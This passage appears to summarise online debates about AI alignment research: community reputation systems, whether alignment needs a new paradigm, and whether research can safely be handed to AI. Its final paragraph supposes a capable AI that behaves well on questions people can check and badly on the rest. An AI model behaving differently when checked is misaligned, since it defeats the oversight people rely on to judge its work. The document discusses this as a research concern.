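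They agreed more about how research communities work. The first speaker argued that researchers have to judge one another's work as well as share information, and that their efforts add up only if they roughly agree on what counts as progress. The team was considering starting a journal, commissioning reviews that take 10 to 15 hours, and changing the site's voting system to give more weight to people whom other respected people trust.

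A voting system of this last kind resembles Google's original method of ranking web pages. In its simplest form, each person's reputation is the sum of what others pass on to them:

rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ rⱼ

where rᵢ is the reputation of person i and wⱼᵢ is the share of person j's endorsements that go to i. Suppose that A and B endorse only each other, and C and D endorse only each other. Then A and B have equal reputations, and so do C and D, but the formula cannot determine which pair ranks higher. Now suppose A fairly gives half of their endorsements to C. The only solution gives A and B a reputation of zero, because some of their reputation leaks to the other pair and none comes back. Practical versions add corrections that prevent such an extreme result. But the example shows why this method is least reliable in a field with rival schools.

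The sceptic worried more broadly that any visible score would encourage people to chase it and follow the crowd instead of making up their own minds. The first speaker answered that no research community has direct access to reality, so all judgments of progress depend on other people anyway. This seems true, but an experiment that can fail still limits what a community can persuade itself of. A reader suggested testing how well the community judges research by taking results that people now value and checking how many votes or citations those results had several years earlier.

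Interpretability gives some reason to hope that paradigm cycles in AI safety can be short. One of its leading teams turned away from sparse autoencoders within about three years, while geologists took decades to make a similar change. But a field can also move on too soon, because in Kuhn's account scientists find anomalies by committing to a paradigm and working out in detail what it predicts.

### Whether small improvements can add up

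All this matters less if alignment doesn't need a new paradigm. In early 2025, Wentworth wrote a post advising people who want to make modest contributions to a large problem. He compared them to friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps. Someone has to find the main route, and directions for a few local streets are useful only if they connect to it.

A commenter replied that many fields have no main route. Companies make AI more capable through better data, network designs, training algorithms, software and chips, and people can improve each of these without knowing much about the others. The gains roughly multiply, so five separate improvements of 20 per cent each make a system about 2.5 times as good (1.2⁵), whatever order they come in. The commenter also gave medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess as examples. The commenter said that new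 paradigms had only occasionally made much of the earlier work in these fields obsolete, and that perhaps no such change would come in AI safety before AI systems replaced human researchers.

Wentworth answered that these fields look like this only because someone has already solved their central problems. Small improvements to deep learning help because deep learning works. If one factor in the multiplication is zero, improving the others achieves nothing. The commenter accepted that an earlier change of paradigm might have been necessary, but pointed out that many people had failed to notice when deep learning's central problem was solved, and that some perhaps still hadn't. People might make the same mistake about alignment, so it could be reasonable to bet on present methods even if they don't obviously suffice.

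A mechanical engineer thought the answer depended on the period one looks at. In robotics, gearboxes were once a serious obstacle, followed by motor power and processor speed, and more recently by computer vision and batteries. There are usually only one or very few large obstacles in a five-year period, but over fifty years the same history looks like a long series of small steps.

Wentworth and the commenter then argued about what should happen before people hand research over to AI. Wentworth was certain that AI safety would go through a paradigm shift before superintelligence. He thought people would need to understand a lot about what comes after present methods to tell whether an AI's research would still hold after the shift. He used the word "slop" for research that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. He thought a safe handover requires people to detect slop and to make sure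 that an AI's more powerful successors also stay aligned. He saw those two tasks as the core of the problem, so he concluded that anyone who can hand over safely has already solved it.

The commenter thought people might get round this by examining an AI's work on other subjects. If they decided its judgment was good enough, they could trust it to choose its own approach, which might not even be alignment research. The commenter also thought that careful, laborious use of existing methods could reduce the risk of a handover to superintelligent systems to perhaps 25 per cent, and was open to arguments that it could be lower. On this estimate, present methods might do a lot of good but would still leave a large risk.

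They came closer to agreeing about the most advanced systems. Wentworth asked whether the commenter imagined planet-sized computers running neural networks. The commenter did not, but thought people might first reach greatly superhuman AI by scaling up machine learning, and could deliberately keep using it so that their safety methods still applied. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this, but thought it very unlikely to happen and wasn't sure it would work even in principle.

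*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* mostly agrees with the commenter. The writer expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or aviation safety, in which engineers add many layers of precautions, more than cryptography, in which one discovery can matter enormously. But the post acknowledges that nobody could have done aviation safety without aerodynamics, or made steam engines properly safe without most of thermodynamics. Engineers in those fields could make separate improvements partly because they had a theory they could use to predict which ones would help.

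Stealth aircraft show how theory and small improvements can combine. According to a commenter under *PSA*, designers of the SR-71, a spy plane more than 30 metres long, used special materials and many small changes to reduce its radar signature to that of a light aircraft. Later engineers used theory to calculate a shape that reduced the signature by a further factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while better materials contributed a factor of only about ten. These figures are rough, and another commenter disputed how much the materials mattered. If they are approximately right, years of small improvements were worth making but left most of the possible gain unachieved.

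People could test part of the disagreement about handovers now. They could give AI systems conceptual questions from several subjects, hold out the ones whose answers experts already know, and see whether good judgment in one subject predicts good judgment in another. If it doesn't, the commenter's plan for deciding which systems to trust is less likely to work. If it does, Wentworth could still reply that a more capable system might behave well on questions people can check and badly on the rest.
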